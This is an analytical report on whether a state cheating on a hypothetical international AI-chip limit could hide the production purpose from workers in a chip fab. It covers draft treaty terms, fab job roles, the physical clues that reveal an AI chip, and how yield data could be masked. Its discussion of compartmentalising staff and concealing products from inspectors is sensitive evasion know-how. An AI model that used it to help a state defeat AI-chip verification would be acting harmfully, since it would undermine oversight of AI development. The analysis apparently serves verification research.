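# Whether engineers in a chip factory could be kept ignorant of a secret production purpose

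## What would be hidden, and from whom

AI chips are the processors that train and run large AI models. They are made in fabs, factories that build chips on thin discs of silicon (wafers), and only a handful of companies run fabs advanced enough to make them. That makes chips one of the easier parts of AI to count, and several proposals for international limits on AI start with them. A state that had accepted such a limit might still want more chips than it had declared. It would have to hide the extra production from inspectors and foreign intelligence services, and one conceivable way to do that is to hide the purpose from most of the people doing the work. Whether a fab could run like that depends on what workers can learn from their own jobs and how much engineers have to tell one another to get the chips working.

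### The kind of agreement in question

No agreement to limit AI chips exists, and none looks close. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown of AI development, and the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Later that month the two countries agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*), but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after their leaders met again in November (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

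*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless sets out what a limit might involve, in the form of a full draft treaty. Under Article 6, an international technical body would coordinate the monitoring of plants that make AI chips or might be making them. Monitoring would begin at fabrication, cover memory as well as processors, and follow finished chips until they were installed in a declared data centre. Plants that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. An executive council, with the United States and China as its initial members, could also cap total output each year, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then withdraw.

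The draft relies on the supply chain being narrow. Scher and colleagues put TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others), at around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuit patterns. They argue that such a chain would be hard to copy in secret, with one large exception, China's emerging domestic industry. The exception matters because a state without its own chipmakers would have little production to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 1.5 million AI chips that year, partly from stockpiled and smuggled foreign components.

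### An undeclared fab, or a declared fab that cheats

A verifier, either an international inspectorate or a rival state, has to check compliance with such an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) separates unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and intelligence operations, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state takes an active part. A cheating state could try to evade the verifier in two ways, which differ in the secrecy they require.

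The state could run an undeclared fab, leaving it off the lists it hands over. Inspectors would then never come, and the state would have to conceal everything about the fab, including the building, the machine purchases, the electricity supply, the staff and the deliveries. The people inside know that they work in a chip fab. If they also know that the agreement obliges their country to declare every such plant, the absence of inspectors is a clue that theirs is undeclared.

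The state could also cheat inside a declared fab, where the building, machines and workforce all have a lawful explanation. It would then only need to hide a product, such as AI chips passed off as another chip, or the quantity produced, if the fab makes more than the state reports. But the hidden work would share machines, engineers and records with the declared work, and the verifier may be on site.

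Experience with nuclear inspections suggests that undeclared sites are the ones inspectors miss. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an early inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite those inspections. All the weapon programmes that the system missed were discovered or ended before they produced a weapon, and the stronger system that followed has no known major failure.

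The two cases can be hard to tell apart. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has two fabs connected by an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis says they are effectively one fab for production, but American regulators treat them as two and have put one of them on a trade blacklist. An inspectorate that accepted a state's account of where a fab ends could face the same problem.

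### How a chip is made

A chip begins as a set of design files that specify the positions of billions of transistors and the wiring between them. Engineers divide the design into layers, and a specialist shop uses it to make masks, the patterned plates a factory uses to print each layer onto the wafer. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks.

In the fab, a machine projects the pattern of a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, lay down new films, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and polish the surface flat. The process then repeats for the next layer. Hundreds of steps, spread over months, turn a blank wafer into a grid of identical dies, the rectangular pieces of patterned silicon that will become chips. The process node, the generation of technology in use, has a label such as "7 nm" and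 determines how densely the transistors are packed.

Testers next press fine probes onto each die to test electrically which ones work. A saw cuts the wafer apart, and the good dies go to packaging.

Packaging an AI chip is a demanding stage in its own right. In the usual arrangement, as Epoch AI describes it, one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, sit next to stacks of memory dies called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both rest on an interposer, a further piece of silicon whose dense copper wiring carries data between them. A single logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several in a package; Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory. The finished package goes through more tests before someone mounts it in a server. Since the memory comes from other fabs, and usually from other companies,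 a secret AI chip would normally involve more than one workforce.

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. A speck of dust or a slightly misaligned layer can ruin a die, and large dies have lower yields because each has more area where a defect can land. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei went from two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres in its Ascend 910C chip to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950.

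The number of wafers needed to make a given number of chips depends on yield. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres. If half of them work, one wafer supplies 40 good dies, enough for 20 chips with two dies each, so 10,000 chips take about 500 wafers. If only a quarter work, they take about 1,000. This rough estimate leaves out packaging losses, which would raise both figures.

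### Four levels of ignorance

People who work on a secret chip could be ignorant of four things: what the chip is, how many the fab makes, who the chips are for, and that making them breaks an agreement. Someone could know one of these without knowing the others.

A technician who looks after an etching machine may see every wafer that goes through it and could keep a reasonably accurate count without learning whether the pattern is for an AI processor or a phone chip. A designer who drew part of the circuit knows what the chip is for and roughly how fast it will run, but may never learn how many wafers the fab has started.

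There is a near-precedent for engineers not knowing who the customer is. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Epoch AI cites, found logic dies made by TSMC. Some TSMC engineers must have known the size of those dies, the node and the number of wafers ordered, but they need not have known that the dies would end up in a Huawei product.

A production planner might know the product, the quantity and the buyer, but still assume that someone in a ministry had declared it all.

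The planner's kind of ignorance is the most valuable to the state, and how hard it is to maintain depends on where the cheating happens. If a declared fab under-reports its output, only someone who sees both the number of chips made and the number reported to the verifier can notice the violation. A government could confine the reported figure to a few officials, so engineers could know everything about the chip and its customer without discovering the cheating. If a declared fab makes a forbidden product, anyone who recognises the chip and has read about the agreement in a newspaper has nearly worked out the secret. The state then has to hide what the chip is, which is much harder. In an undeclared fab, the violation is the plant's absence from a list that few employees would ever see, though some employees would eventually wonder why no inspector had come.

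### Why ignorance would help

A state can tell its engineers the truth and still keep a project secret, relying on loyalty, money or fear to keep them quiet. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers built a prototype EUV machine. The recruits knew what they were building. They received identity cards under false names and were told that nobody outside the compound could know about the work or even that they were there. Huawei's wider chip effort sounds compartmentalized, with each person given only the information needed for their task. One source told Reuters that its teams work in isolation and "don't know what the other teams work on".

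Both examples show that large semiconductor projects can run under heavy internal secrecy, but neither involves a broken treaty or shows that an engineer can be unaware of what chip he is working on. The laboratory also shows that loyalty can fail, since the story reached the press through people who knew about the project.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among six possible layers of verification, but calls the effectiveness of both unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie without detection. Keeping engineers ignorant would help the state against both measures, because someone who does not know of a violation cannot knowingly report it and has nothing to lie about when an inspector asks.

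A state could greatly reduce the risk of a report by cutting the number of people who know of the violation from thousands to dozens. Suppose that each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of everyone else. If 2,000 people know, the chance that a year passes without a report is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14 percent. If 50 people know, it is about 95 percent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is arbitrary, and real people do not decide independently (one arrest may silence a hundred others), but it is hard to dispute that the risk falls when fewer people know.

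The secret would still be at risk even if staff knew of no violation, because they could describe what they handled. Proposed fab inspections and whistleblower protections could let a verifier combine these descriptions. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), for example, suggests neutral verification authorities.

The idea's feasibility therefore depends on whether the people who make a chip can stay ignorant, at any of the four levels, and still do their jobs, and if so, on how many working chips would be lost as a result. Engineers raise yield partly by comparing what they see, which is harder when teams can't share information freely. If these restrictions cut the yield from a half to a quarter, the state in the example above would have to run 500 more wafers through the fab, and a verifier might notice the extra machine time and materials.

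## What each job in a fab reveals about the product

A fab worker could recognise an AI chip without being told what it is, because AI chips look different from most other silicon. But the differences are visible only at certain points in production, and many jobs never take a worker near those points.

### Physical clues to an AI chip

Almost everyone in a fab knows the process node, because it determines which machines and recipes they use. But an engineer who knows only the node can rule out little besides cheap, simple chips. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists smartphone chips and high-performance computing products on both its 3 nm and 5 nm technologies, and TSMC's 7 nm family also serves consumer electronics and cars.

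Die area is more informative, and anyone who sees a wafer map can work it out. A wafer map is the grid on which test and inspection software marks the position of each die and whether it works. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, a common estimate of the number of dies is

N = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here πd²/4S is the wafer's area divided by the area of one die, and πd/√(2S) corrects for the incomplete dies around the wafer's round edge. On a 300 mm wafer, a die of 100 square millimetres (roughly a phone processor) gives 707 minus 67, or about 640 dies. A die of 400 square millimetres gives about 143, and one of 665 gives about 80. Real counts are slightly lower because the formula ignores the wafer's unusable rim and the lanes where the saw cuts.

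The calculation also works backwards, so someone who sees about 80 dies on a map can tell that each is roughly 665 square millimetres. They can also just count across and down the grid. If it is 15 dies each way, each die measures about 20 millimetres by 20.

According to Epoch AI's figures, the two larger examples are the logic dies of Huawei's Ascend 910C and Ascend 950. Huawei switched to the smaller die, probably to improve yield. The switch also made the chip less conspicuous, because few products need a die of 665 square millimetres, while many server processors and graphics chips are around 400.

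The layout, meaning the arrangement of circuits on the die, reveals more about the chip's function. Much of an AI processor consists of one block of arithmetic units, copied dozens of times or more, with memory beside each copy. Repetition alone is weak evidence of an AI processor, since a Bitcoin-mining chip also consists almost entirely of copies of one circuit. An engineer would have to recognize what the block contains, and it takes some training to tell an array of multipliers from other dense logic.

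The connection to memory is another clue. One stack of HBM has at least 1,024 data lines, whereas a gaming graphics processor usually has no more than 512 connecting it to all of its memory. On the die, an HBM connection appears as long rows of identical contacts along the edges. In the finished package, the interposer under the logic and memory can cover roughly 4,700 square millimetres, 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. TSMC qualified interposers of this size in 2025.

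HBM is probably the best single clue that a chip is for AI, but a chip without it could still be an AI chip. Epoch AI thinks that one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, uses cheaper memory similar to the kind in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic for HBM. Epoch estimates that the 950PR makes up half of Huawei's AI chip production in 2026. A packaging worker who believed that every AI chip has HBM would wrongly conclude that none of those chips were for AI. The HBM version uses the same compute die, so staff who see only that die could not tell which version it was for.

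Other products share each of these clues to some extent:

| Clue | Gaming graphics processors | Network switch and router chips | Large programmable chips (FPGAs) | Bitcoin-mining chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced node | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Die of 400 mm² or more | Larger models | Often | Larger models | No |
| Repeated arithmetic blocks with memory | Yes | Repeated blocks, little arithmetic | Yes | Repeated blocks, little memory |
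| Very wide memory interface | Rarely | Some | Some | No |
| HBM in a large package | Rarely | Some | Some | No |

The clues are much stronger in combination. A large die full of multipliers, with HBM around it, is almost certainly an AI chip, a processor for scientific computing (often the same hardware) or one of a few expensive programmable chips. Someone who sees only the die area could reasonably believe the fab was making network switches.

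### Who works in a fab

At the end of 2025 TSMC had 90,557 employees: 24,917 technicians, 11,368 assistant engineers and clerical staff, 44,690 professionals and 9,582 managers. Those figures include people who never enter a fab. Karsten and Koslosky (2026) report in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* that scientists and engineers make up 39 percent of the U.S. fabrication workforce. Technicians, who install, calibrate and repair the machines, hold nearly half of all foundry jobs. Neither source divides the engineers by speciality.

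Job adverts, mostly TSMC's, give a good idea of what each speciality handles. They describe commercial fabs where engineers are supposed to know what they are working on, so a secretive fab could remove some of the duties. The ratings below are inferences from those duties about whether someone in each job could stay ignorant at each of the four levels.

| Job | Handles daily | What the chip is | How many | Who for | That it breaks an agreement |
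|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or technician | Dashboards, alarms, wafer boxes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Equipment engineer | Machine uptime, repairs, suppliers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Single-step process engineer | Recipes and measurements for one step | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Process integration engineer | The whole flow, experiments on each product | Unlikely | Partly | Partly | Depends |
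| Lithography-correction or mask-data engineer | Full-chip layout, mask files | Unlikely | Yes | Mostly | Depends |
| Yield or defect engineer | Wafer maps, defect images | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Depends |
| Product or test engineer | Test results, chip performance, layout | No | Partly | Unlikely | Depends |
| Failure analyst | Failed dies, microscope images, layout | Unlikely | Yes | Mostly | Depends |
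| Packaging engineer | Finished dies, memory, interposers | Unlikely | Unlikely | Mostly | Depends |
| Production planner | Orders, wafer starts, delivery dates | Mostly | No | Partly | Depends |

For most jobs, "Depends" means that workers could stay ignorant if the state under-reports its output of a lawful chip, but probably not if the agreement bans the chip itself. Planners know the output, so whether they could stay ignorant depends on whether they ever see the declared figure.

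### Jobs close to the machines

Operators in a modern fab don't handle wafers much. The wafers travel between machines in sealed boxes, usually 25 to a box, on overhead tracks, and software routes them. According to a TSMC advert for operators in Taiwan, 30 percent of the work is in the cleanroom and the rest is in an office, where staff monitor the machines through an automated dispatch system. In the cleanroom, they pack and unpack wafer boxes and take stock of materials. When an alarm goes off, TSMC's technicians follow decision trees and set procedures. At TSMC's subsidiary in Kumamoto, Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (2026), technicians also push urgent batches through the line and clean the ports where machines take in wafers. An urgent batch suggests that somebody important wants it, but none of this work requires knowing what the chip does.

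A technician can count wafers more easily than identify what they are for. But the same wafers return to the same kind of machine dozens of times as their layers build up, so the technician would need batch numbers to avoid counting them repeatedly. The quantities can also be small. The 500 wafers in the earlier example fill just 20 boxes. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, and a technician there would have no reason to notice one more. In a fab that made only one product, technicians would know that every box held the same thing, even if they had no idea what it was.

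TSMC (2026) asks equipment engineers to keep machines running, trace faults, install new tools and manage suppliers, and lists no duties tied to a product. These engineers know how many machines the fab has and how often each is idle, which gives them a rough sense of the most wafers the fab could process.

An engineer responsible for a single step, such as etching or polishing, designs experiments on that step and uses statistics to keep it stable. TSMC's advert for this job (2026) mentions no product either. An etching engineer cares about the depth and width of a trench, which depend more on the node and the density of the pattern than on what the circuit computes. But a senior process engineer at TSMC also works with other teams on "specific requests from TSMC's customers". A manager could presumably pass on these requests without naming the customer.

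Lithography is the exception among these steps. The machine exposes at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, and the engineer who sets it up has to know how the dies fit into that rectangle. Only one die of 665 square millimetres fits in an exposure, compared with several phone processors. So this engineer knows the die area before anyone tests a wafer.

### Jobs that follow the whole chip

Process integration engineers make the hundreds of separate steps work together as one flow, so they see much more. TSMC (2026) wants them to run experiments that improve yield and performance "for each specific product", and looks for candidates with experience of how a product's layout affects its yield, electrical tests and reliability. At TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, according to ESMC's *Process Integration Engineer (m/f/d)* (2025), they coordinate the process and equipment engineers and join the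 product and quality teams in investigating low yield. A code name would hide little from integration engineers, because they need the die size, the electrical targets and much of the layout, which together are probably enough to identify a large processor built for arithmetic. The customer's identity would be easier to hide. TSMC's *Module Integration Engineer* lists talking to customers among the duties, but someone else could do that.

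Lithography-correction and mask-data engineers come closest to seeing the design itself. Light blurs at the scale of modern circuits, so engineers distort the shapes on the mask in advance so that the right shapes appear on the wafer. TSMC (2026) describes this as correction of the full-chip layout. According to a separate TSMC (2026) advert, the company's mask-data engineers handle the tape-out (the handover of a finished design for manufacture), verify the mask files and convert the patterns. Handshake's *PIDS*, a listing for an engineer who prepares new designs for production, covers the customer's mask data and the setup of the process flow, so one person sees both the design and its route through the fab.

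An incurious mask engineer might process an AI chip without recognising it, because software does most of the pattern correction and the engineer may look closely only at a few trouble spots, each far smaller than a grain of sand. But the engineer has the complete file, and zooming out shows the repeated blocks and the memory connections along the edges. A designer could try to disguise these features, but the arithmetic units and memory would still take up area. Mask engineers do not learn from the file how many wafers will be printed, because the same set of masks can print ten or many thousands.

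Yield and defect engineers learn more about the chip's layout than about what its circuits are for. They use wafer maps to find where and why dies fail, so they know the die area. They also set up optical and electron-beam inspection machines, which often find defects by comparing one die with its neighbour. In regular memory, the machines can compare neighbouring cells instead, but an engineer first has to mark where the memory is. That reveals how much of the die is memory and how it is arranged. An engineer who knew this might still believe a cover story that the chip was for a network switch, at least until someone asked why failures in a particular block mattered so much.

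Product and test engineers would be very difficult to fool. In TSMC's *Product Design Engineer, Yield & Quality* (2026), they analyse test bins (the categories into which a tester sorts dies by how they fail or perform), trace faults back to a stage of the process, and review layouts before tape-out. In other TSMC adverts, product engineers work with the customer to raise the yield of a new product, and on its Chinese-language recruitment page TSMC promises them an all-round understanding of the product. The purpose can be explicit, as in Intel's *Foundry Product Engineer*, where the work includes tracking batches of wafers and checking that a foundry's transistors suit high-performance computing.

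Some testing jobs reveal less. In a common type of test, a machine feeds long strings of ones and zeros through the circuits and compares the output with stored answers. Someone could run that test all day without learning what the chip computes. Measuring how fast the processor runs real calculations does reveal this, and whoever decides whether a die with a few dead arithmetic blocks is still good enough to sell has to know what the blocks are for.

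Failure analysts examine individual dies that have failed. TSMC's *Failure Analysis Engineer* (2025) lists electron microscopes, ion beams and probes fine enough to touch single transistors, along with "product layout study for fault isolation". If an electrical test shows that one memory block gives the wrong answer, the analyst uses the layout to find that block on the die, then cuts into the silicon there. The analyst can learn a great deal about the product from the layout, but almost nothing from a microscope image a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Because the analyst handles few samples, they could easily not know how many wafers the fab makes.

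### Packaging and planning

In packaging, an AI chip is obvious to the naked eye, because the engineer mounts two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory on an interposer. The machines are also a clue. TSMC's packaging equipment engineers look after tools for CoWoS, among others. CoWoS is TSMC's method of joining logic dies and high-bandwidth memory on an interposer. TSMC's annual report presents it as a service for high-performance computing and lists a different packaging method for smartphones.

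Packaging engineers can also learn both what the chip is and how many are made. Inside the fab, few people know both. A mask-data engineer can identify the chip but doesn't know the quantity, while a planner knows the quantity but may have only a product code. Packaging engineers see the chip itself, and every finished processor passes through their lines. A state could divide the packaging among several sites so that nobody saw the total, but people at each site could still recognise the chip unless, like the 950PR, it lacked the usual HBM.

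Production planners have the clearest view of quantity. Their duties at TSMC (2025) include scheduling wafers, tracking those in progress, managing priority batches and ensuring on-time delivery to customers. They need to know how many steps a product takes and when it is due, but they can do this work with only a code for the product. Ordinary foundries already divide some of this knowledge between jobs. In SemiWiki's *Corporate Planning Organization*, a repost of TSMC vacancies, account planners arrange deliveries for important customers, while fab planners deal with capacity and batches. A fab planner could therefore know that 2,000 wafers a month were going to "product 47" without ever learning who the customer was, although the account planner would know.

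### Changing a mask

A state might try to avoid explaining a new product by passing off a secret design as a revision of an existing chip. Baker and colleagues interviewed someone with hardware manufacturing experience who thought many people in the company would, by default, know about a change to a chip's mask. The normal procedure involves paper trails and several layers of sign-off, software enforces the approvals, and the company physically tests chips for anomalies.

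That is one person's account, and Baker and colleagues cite it in discussing how a state might tamper with the chips that verification relies on, which is a smaller change than replacing an entire product. The account also says "by default", and a government that controlled the company could order an exception to the usual approvals, although the exception might itself attract attention. People can also know that a mask has changed without knowing why. Engineers often revise masks to fix faults, so someone who approves the twelfth revision of a memory chip has no special reason to be suspicious. But if the revised chip had 143 dies on a wafer instead of 640, everyone who used the wafer map would see that it was a different product.

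### Where ignorance is plausible

Operators, technicians, equipment engineers and most engineers who work on a single step could easily do their jobs without knowing what the chip is. Technicians, assistant engineers and clerical staff make up 40 percent of TSMC's workforce, and adding the engineers who look after machines and single steps might well bring the share above half. Production planners would know the quantity, but they need not know the product either. Yield engineers could perhaps believe for a while that they were making a different large chip. Integration, mask-data, product and packaging engineers, and failure analysts, could not plausibly do their normal jobs for months without recognising an AI processor.

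Suppose a fab employs 2,000 people and 39 percent are engineers, as in the American chip workforce. If we guess that half of those 780 engineers work on equipment or single steps, the other 390 or so might recognise the chip. If the agreement bans that chip, all of them could work out that the fab is breaking the rules. Under the earlier assumption about how likely each of them is to report the violation, the chance that nobody reports it within a year is about 68 percent, compared with 14 percent if all 2,000 employees knew.

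Automation could reduce the 390. TSMC already uses machine learning in yield analysis and defect inspection, where engineers would otherwise study the maps and images. Without that automation, the state could not do without most of these people, because they find out why dies fail.

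## How engineers raise yield, and what they must tell one another

Yield learning means finding the causes of failed dies and removing them one by one. It takes many people because there are so many possible causes. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, estimated that a chipmaking process of the time had about 1,000 settings for engineers to control and a similar number of environmental conditions, all of which interact. No engineer watches all of them, so the people who run the machines, test the dies and know the design have to share information. A state that wanted to hide the product would have to remove anything that reveals it from that information without stopping the exchange.

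### From a failed die to a new recipe

Suppose the yield of a chip that the fab knows only as product 47 drops from 50 to 45 percent.

The first evidence may come from inspection machines, which scan a sample of wafers after certain steps and record the position, size and layer of each defect they find. Coverage is patchy. *Factorial Analysis and Forecasting of Integrated-Circuit Yield* (Baron, Takken and colleagues, 2004) used IBM data in which staff had classified only a small portion of the defects by type, and many wafers had just one inspected layer. The inspection team sends the yield engineers a wafer number and a list of coordinates, sometimes with images. Both groups can use that list without knowing what the chip does.

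After the last step, the testers probe each die and send the yield engineers a map of the failures, usually with a category for each. They also measure simple test structures in the lanes between the dies to check whether transistors and wires have the right electrical properties.

A yield engineer then overlays the maps to see whether the dies with defects are the ones that failed. Chen, in *Process Control Method for Accelerating LED Manufacturing Yield, Agility, and Profitability*, stresses that the maps must line up accurately, so both teams must use the same wafer numbers and coordinates. The engineer also needs each wafer's history, including which machines handled it and how long it waited between steps. If most of the bad wafers went through one etching chamber, the engineer would suspect that chamber.

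Software can now do some of this matching. *SemiFA* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that write failure-analysis reports. In one case, the agents examined a straight scratch across 12 dies. They linked it to a pressure fault in the part of a machine that grips the wafer, logged 45 minutes before the inspection, and recommended a new gasket. The diagnosis used an image and a machine log, but no information about the circuit.

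Other failures leave no visible trace, so engineers have to infer the cause from electrical symptoms. *Design of Collaborative Engineering Data System (CEDS)*, by Fan, Chang and Chang, describes a table that electrical-test engineers and defect engineers build together, with process steps down the side and electrical measurements along the top. Each cell records how strongly a fault at that step shifts that measurement, and in which direction. Most of this knowledge is about the process and would carry over to other products. But much of what engineers know is never recorded in such a table. Fan and colleagues say that a fab taking over a new process often receives only the main results, while the rest stays in the developers' heads or in scattered documents.

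Once the engineers suspect a step of lowering yield, they test it with a split-lot experiment. Just before that step, they divide a batch, treat half the wafers with a new recipe and half with the old one, and then recombine them so that all go through the same remaining steps. At the end they compare the average yield of the two halves. The engineer in charge has to tell the process engineers, planners and operators which wafers get which recipe, and the testers have to report the yield of each wafer separately. Mistakes are common. One person told Bohn that up to a third of such batches went through the wrong processing somewhere.

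If the new recipe works, the fab adopts it for every wafer. It must announce the change fairly widely, because a change at one step can cause trouble at another. In *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, Leachman (2014) describes a survey of five chipmakers' fabs in 2002 and 2003, which found that seemingly harmless changes to the water supply, solvents or cleaning had caused yields to crash.

The whole loop often takes several quarters when engineers have to wait for finished wafers and final tests, according to *Advanced High Throughput e-Beam Inspection with DirectScan* (Strojwas, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2022).

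### The arithmetic of yield

Let A be the area of a die in square centimetres and D the defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. An average die then has A·D such defects. If the defects land independently of one another, the share of dies with none is

Y = exp(−A·D)

where Y is the yield. This is the Poisson model. With D at 0.1, a phone processor of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 90 percent, while an AI die of 6.65 square centimetres has a yield of 51 percent. If D doubles to 0.2, the AI die's yield falls to 26 percent.

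Defect densities from different layers add up. If one layer contributes 0.02 of the total of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, eliminating its defects would raise the AI die's yield from 51 to 59 percent. A manager can give the engineers responsible for that layer a target defect density without telling them the size of the die. They might still guess that the die is large if the manager cares a great deal about removing that 0.02, because the same improvement would raise the phone processor's yield only from 90 to 92 percent.

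In practice defects cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the Poisson model predicts. Leachman finds the model accurate for small dies or low defect densities but too pessimistic for large dies, and gives the negative binomial model as a more flexible alternative:

Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

The cluster parameter α is smaller when defects cluster more. Engineers can estimate it as m²/(v − m), where m is the average number of defects per die and v is the variance of that number. If dies have one defect on average, with a variance of 1.5, α is 2. At that value, the AI die's yield would be 56 percent at a defect density of 0.1 and 36 percent at 0.2. When α is above about 10, the two models predict nearly the same yield.

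Whether a particle makes a chip fail depends on the particle's size and the wiring where it lands. The critical area for a given particle size is the part of the layout where the particle's centre must land to cause a failure. For example, a conducting particle of diameter x might land on long parallel wires of width w, separated by gaps of width s. It can't join two wires if x is smaller than s. For larger particles, the critical area is a fraction (x − s)/(w + s) of the total area, until it reaches the whole area at x = 2s + w. If the wires and gaps are each 20 nanometres wide, a 30-nanometre particle causes a short circuit in a quarter of the places where it could land, and a 60-nanometre particle causes one wherever it lands.

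To predict yield from particle counts, engineers add up the contributions of all sizes:

Y = exp(−∫ C(x)·p(x) dx)

Here C(x) is the critical area for particles of size x, and p(x) is the density of particles of that size, including harmless ones. Computing C(x) requires the full layout, but the result is just a curve, which a designer could give to the fab's yield engineers without showing them the layout.

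The kill ratio measures the damage from real defects. It is the estimated chance that a defect of a certain kind ruins a die that would otherwise have worked:

K = 1 − Y(dies with the defect)/Y(clean dies)

If 30 percent of the dies with the defect work, compared with 75 percent of the clean dies, K is 1 − 0.30/0.75, or 0.6. If one die in ten has the defect, removing the defect would raise the overall yield from 70.5 to 75 percent. Engineers use figures like this to decide which problem to work on first.

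Ono, Iwata and Watanabe (2002), in *Accuracy of yield impact calculation based on kill ratio*, tested the kill ratio method on simulated maps and got inaccurate results when inspection reports contained many harmless defects, or when dies failed because their electrical properties had drifted. Engineers can calculate the ratio without knowing what the product is, but they need inspection and test results for the same dies. A fab that gave the inspection and test teams different wafer numbers, with nobody to translate between them, could not calculate it.

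### Defects that come from the layout

Random defects, such as specks of dust, can land anywhere, while systematic defects have a cause that repeats. Some systematic defects come from the process alone. For example, films are often uneven near the edge of a wafer, and edge losses were the biggest systematic problem across the fabs in Leachman's survey. Other systematic defects come from the layout, when a particular arrangement of shapes prints or etches badly and fails far more often than its neighbours, on die after die.

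In Leachman's figures, eight of 11 products lost more yield to systematic causes than to the constant background of random defects. The systematic losses include edge losses and bursts of contamination, so the figures don't show how much came from the layout. Semiconductor Engineering's *Systematic Yield Issues Now Top Priority At Advanced Nodes* reported in 2022 that systematic problems were overtaking random defects as the main concern in the most advanced processes. KLA, which makes inspection machines, said in 2018 that random defects account for most of the remaining loss once a fab is near the top of its yield curve. The two claims are compatible because KLA is describing fabs that have already fixed their systematic problems. A secret AI chip would probably be a new design, perhaps on an immature process, so its engineers would still have systematic problems to fix.

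A fab can study random defects without using the product by printing a test vehicle, a chip made only to measure the process. Hess and Weiland (1996), in *Issues on the Size and Outline of Killer Defects*, used test chips made by several companies in Germany and the United States. One of their designs has 276 small areas filled with fine parallel wires. Any two wires run side by side in only one area, so when a defect shorts them together, the tester knows which area it is in. Hess and Weiland measured hundreds of defects this way and found that only 23 percent were close to round, although yield formulas usually treat them as discs. Every engineer in a secretive fab could work on a chip like this, because it contains none of the product's circuits.

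But such a chip can only show failures in the patterns it contains. *Speeding Up Failure Analysis Using Fab and Design Data*, written by Desineni and Pan for the American foundry GlobalFoundries, explains that the test structures between dies capture only a tiny fraction of the patterns in a product's logic circuits. Engineers therefore can't find every layout problem by studying test structures alone. A solution for one design may also fail on a derivative of it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Insights Into IC Process Defectivity*.

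A newer method places the test structures inside the product. *Product Design Enhancement With Test Structures For Non-Contact Detection Of Yield Detractors* (2025) proposes using them to monitor the main causes of failure on production wafers, including buried defects that optical scans of the surface tend to miss.

 

Strojwas and colleagues, who work for a company that sells electron-beam machines for reading such test structures, say that 5 to 15 percent of the space in the logic areas of most advanced chips is empty. One 7 nm product had 105 million test structures in the logic area of each die. An engineer can see which of them have failed without knowing what the neighbouring circuits do, but somebody with the full layout has to place them.

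### Which data give the product away

Engineers who study the product itself use five kinds of data, listed here from least to most revealing. The entries on masking are inferences from how engineers use each kind.

| Data | What they disclose | How a fab could mask them | What engineers would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail by die position | Die size and yield | Report only the yield of each zone of the wafer | Matching failures to individual defects |
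| Failure categories | Roughly which parts of the chip fail | Replace names with numbers | Hints about the faulty process step |
| Layout coordinates | The shapes around a failure | Show only a small window | Finding the same pattern elsewhere |
| Circuit description | Enough to work out the function | Let a few people run the diagnosis and release only locations | The chance for others to question the diagnosis |
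| Meaning of the tests | Purpose and required performance | Hardly possible | Judging which failures matter |

A pass/fail map is easy to share under a code name, but it still shows the die size. If a fab hid the grid by reporting only "edge" and "centre" yields, its engineers could no longer calculate a kill ratio, though they could still see edge losses and many machine faults.

Failure categories reveal a little more. Engineers could still notice that category 14 failures clustered near the edge of the wafer without knowing that category 14 meant a memory failure. But they would not know to examine the steps that matter most to memory. Leachman also found that comparing yields by block within a die, such as memory against logic, sometimes gave important insight into a problem. Doing that for an AI chip would show engineers its repeated blocks.

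Failure analysts need coordinates because they can't search billions of transistors with a microscope. Coordinates are easiest to find in memory, where the regular grid lets a tester work out which cell has failed. For logic, software can use the layout to narrow the search, and *Root Cause Deconvolution* (Eide, 2014) reports that this reduces the suspect area by up to 85 percent. An analyst who saw only a window of the layout a few micrometres wide could still cut into the right place, but someone else would have to check whether the same arrangement of shapes occurred in many other places on the die.

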